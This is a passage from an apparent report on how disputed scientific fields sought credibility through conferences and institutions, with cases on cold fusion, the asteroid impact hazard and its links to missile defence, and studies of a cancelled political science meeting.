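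### Cold fusion's separate conferences

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at about room temperature. Within months, cold fusion had the university's backing and a research centre, the National Cold Fusion Institute, for which the state of Utah provided about $5 million. It gained this support far sooner than any of the four fields did.

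Cold fusion also faced its critics sooner. On 1 May 1989, the physicist Steven Koonin and the chemist Nathan Lewis, both of the California Institute of Technology, presented the case against it at an American Physical Society meeting in Baltimore. Their colleague David Goodstein judged in Engineering & Science (1994) that their talks had put cold fusion outside mainstream science after only five weeks. A discipline's own conference can destroy credibility as well as provide it if the experts in the room are willing to object, but nobody objected at Foresight's 1998 lunch.

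The Utah institute closed in 1991, but the researchers had already begun a conference series, which Atomic Insights' *How Hot is Cold Fusion?* traces to 1990 and which still continues. The sociologist Bart Simon studied how the field survived in his book *Undead Science*. According to Britz's critical review, also titled *Undead Science*, Simon's main point is that cold fusion died for most scientists but lives on in a parallel community. Some members are retired and work at home, some are amateurs, and others divert money from grants meant for other work. Britz thought Simon was weak on the chemistry and physics, but that matters less for an account of how the community survived.

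A series like this can sustain work on a subject without making it more acceptable. Members have somewhere to report results and meet newcomers, but physicists who reject the subject have little reason to come. AI safety's forums have a similar weakness, though many of their users also publish at major conferences.

Huw Price, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks that scientists dismissed cold fusion too easily. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) describes the field as caught in a "reputation trap". Few respected scientists examine the evidence because doing so with an open mind risks their standing, so the field's poor reputation persists. Price worries that a warning about a catastrophe could fall into the same trap, and that millions of people might die if it were wrongly dismissed.

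He is also unusually open about the Cambridge centre's purpose. The founders knew that some of their subjects seemed "flakey", and meant to use Cambridge and their eminent supporters as a "reputational counterweight". In 2017 the centre held a workshop on scientific mavericks, with speakers on nanotechnology risk, AI risk, geoengineering and cold fusion.

Price's own example shows why scientists hesitate. In 2015 he wrote about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor. Price cited two tests by Swedish and Italian physicists, a US patent and reports of a successful trial in Florida, and thought that fraud or a large measurement error was becoming less likely. The next year Rossi's American backer said it could not confirm his results, and the two sides fought in court until settling in 2017. Also in 2015, Google agreed to fund a separate investigation by about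 30 researchers, who reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of cold fusion.

Scientists can neglect a claim for bad reasons even if it is false. Price has a good argument for paying someone to check unlikely claims, as Google did, when mistakes would have serious consequences. A respected university can make such a check possible, but it can't guarantee that the result will support the claim.

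### A hazard that astronomers could count

Asteroid impacts had a similar "giggle factor", yet scientists and governments came to take them seriously. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) is an insider's account by the astronomer Clark Chapman, who helped bring this about.

A few scientists had warned about impacts since the 1940s. In the late 1960s an engineering class at MIT worked out how to stop an asteroid heading for Earth and published its plan as "Project Icarus". According to Chapman, the study led to nothing, despite MIT's reputation.

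By 1980 there was much more evidence. Spacecraft had photographed craters across the solar system, and scientists could use the ages of Moon rocks to estimate how often large objects hit. That year Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues described a 65-million-year-old layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. They proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs.

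NASA held a workshop on the present-day danger of impacts at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981. Participants drafted a 90-page report, but their chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, was too busy to finish it, and NASA never released it. Two conferences at Snowbird, Utah, in 1981 and 1988 helped persuade most scientists outside palaeontology that an impact had caused the dinosaurs' extinction. In 1991 researchers identified the crater, buried under Mexico's Yucatán peninsula.

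The same scientists did not immediately accept that people were in danger. The organisers of the 1988 conference rejected a paper on the subject by Chapman and David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, fearing it would disrupt a rational discussion of the dinosaurs. After an appeal, they allowed a poster but not a talk. This looks like boundary work by people whose own idea had only recently won respect.

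Chapman and Morrison published a popular book in 1989, and Congress asked NASA in 1990 to study how to find and stop dangerous asteroids. In 1992 a committee led by Morrison proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. NASA did little about it. NASA's Wesley Huntress saw the search as competition for the basic research he preferred.

*Science* declined to review Chapman and Morrison's technical paper, and *Nature* published it in early 1994. That July, fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. Chapman thinks the subject might have languished without the comet. Morrison likewise wrote in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (2005) that the danger had become widely recognised only within the previous decade.

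The comet changed public opinion more than it changed budgets. Congress asked for another plan before the last fragment had hit, but by the time the plan arrived a year later, interest had faded and NASA advised against funding it. In 1998 astronomers mistakenly announced that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and two films about impacts came out. Congress held hearings, and NASA promised to roughly double its spending on searches. The events and films evidently mattered, but they helped people who already had a costed plan from expert meetings.

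Astronomers could also make measurable progress. NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. The National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023) estimates that there are about 1,000 and that surveys have found roughly 95 per cent of them, none of which is a current threat. Once an asteroid is found, other astronomers can check its orbit and rule out a collision for many years. Nobody can make a similar count of future machines that might escape control.

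### Did asteroid research help to justify weapons?

As the field succeeded, it gained unwelcome allies. In "Colliding Worlds" (2007), the science studies scholar Felicity Mellor argued that asteroid researchers had helped to legitimise weapons in space. They had repeatedly met scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme known as "Star Wars". Their accounts of asteroids also resembled much science fiction, with an unpredictable threat from space and a technological rescue. Mellor argued that telling the story this way, with a weapon as its natural ending, drew the astronomers towards military solutions.

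The astronomers remember trying to restrain the weapons scientists. Morrison (2003) describes a closed workshop at Los Alamos in January 1992, where the physicist Edward Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood were prominent. Wood had claimed that objects only four metres across caused hundreds of deaths a year, and most of the weapons scientists presented ways to shoot them down. Morrison and Shoemaker explained that such small objects break up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Some astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that the asteroids Wood described were about the size of a missile. Time magazine reported suspicions that the "Star Wars" scientists were using the asteroid threat to save their jobs.

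At a 1993 meeting in Erice, Sicily, Teller wanted to practise deflecting asteroids with nuclear explosives, but nearly everyone else opposed him. The final statement said that "many of us" thought construction and testing could wait until there was a specific threat, but it also supported further study of defences. Carl Sagan worried that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, but he still favoured looking for asteroids. Sagan and Ostro estimated in 1994 that an impact by an object about 1.5 kilometres wide would probably kill more than a billion people, and thought better assessments would be cheap.

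The astronomers' opposition is a good answer to any suggestion that they wanted weapons in space, but a weaker one to Mellor, whose argument is about the effect of their work. Morrison wrote a book chapter with Teller, and a military telescope programme made more than half of the world's near-Earth asteroid discoveries in mid-1998. Chapman also cites a 1996 press report that Chinese officials had objected to a nuclear test ban because nuclear bombs might be useful against asteroids. In 1997 Congress tried to fund missile defence research that its supporters "billed as asteroid defense", according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*.

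But President Clinton vetoed that money, and the alliance also harmed the astronomers. Press coverage of Los Alamos was scornful, and Chapman thinks the controversy over Teller was one reason NASA kept its distance from the subject. There was also an alternative to bombs. The geophysicist Jay Melosh campaigned for ramming asteroids instead, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing an unarmed spacecraft into it.

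### What a cancelled conference cost

Case histories can't show how much difference a meeting makes, because people who attend usually differ from those who don't. In August 2012 a hurricane led the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans two days before it was due to start. This allowed a better test, because the programme was already complete and economists could see which papers and people would have been there.

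De Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, compared papers from this meeting and a similar one over several years. They used a method called difference-in-differences to test whether the cancelled meeting's papers fell behind by more than the usual gap between the two. Across 29,142 papers, they found that presentation at the conference made a paper five percentage points more likely to be cited within four years. An earlier version of the study, reported by Times Higher Education, found that newcomers and authors from less prestigious universities gained the most downloads. Outsiders warning of an emerging risk might therefore benefit more than most presenters.

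AMI Magazine's *Hurricane blows a hole in conference output* reports that the same cancellation made academics 16 per cent less likely to write a paper with someone else who would have attended.

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017) reports an experiment that Kevin Boudreau and his colleagues ran at Harvard Medical School. They randomly assigned researchers who were interested in a grant to 90-minute sessions where they could share information. Being in the same session raised a pair's chance of applying for a grant together from 0.16 to 0.28 per cent. That is a 75 per cent increase, but only about one extra application for every 830 pairs. A conference of 150 people contains 11,175 pairs, so it would lead to about 13 extra joint applications if the effect were the same for all of them, which is unlikely. Even a few could matter to a field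 with only a few dozen researchers.

These studies are the best evidence that meetings cause some of the citations and joint applications that follow them. But the people studied already belonged to accepted disciplines, and citing someone or applying jointly with them doesn't mean changing one's mind about a disputed claim. None of the studies tested whether a conference can make scientists accept a subject they had dismissed.

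### The choice of cases

Parapsychology shows that academic venues aren't enough to win acceptance, even with decades of effort and a vote of the AAAS council. It is harder to say whether they are necessary. Chemists and governments accepted that certain refrigerants and spray-can gases damage the ozone layer after Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published in *Nature* in 1974 and other scientists made measurements. But Molina and Rowland were already chemists, so they did not have to found a field to be taken seriously.

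These cases are not a random sample. The report includes nanotechnology, astrobiology, biosecurity and AI risk because they show the use of academic venues clearly, and all four got at least a hearing. Parapsychology and cold fusion failed, but famously enough for sociologists to study them. Movements that never persuaded a university to host them probably left few records, and their absence makes venues look more effective than they are. The sample may also be biased in the other direction, because subjects that need to rely on a university's credibility often have the weakest evidence.

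A better test would compare movements that narrowly won an institution's support with similar ones that narrowly failed to win it. The records for such a study may exist, since universities keep minutes and the AAAS turned down the parapsychologists three times before admitting them. Researchers would have to choose the cases from those records before finding out how each movement fared.
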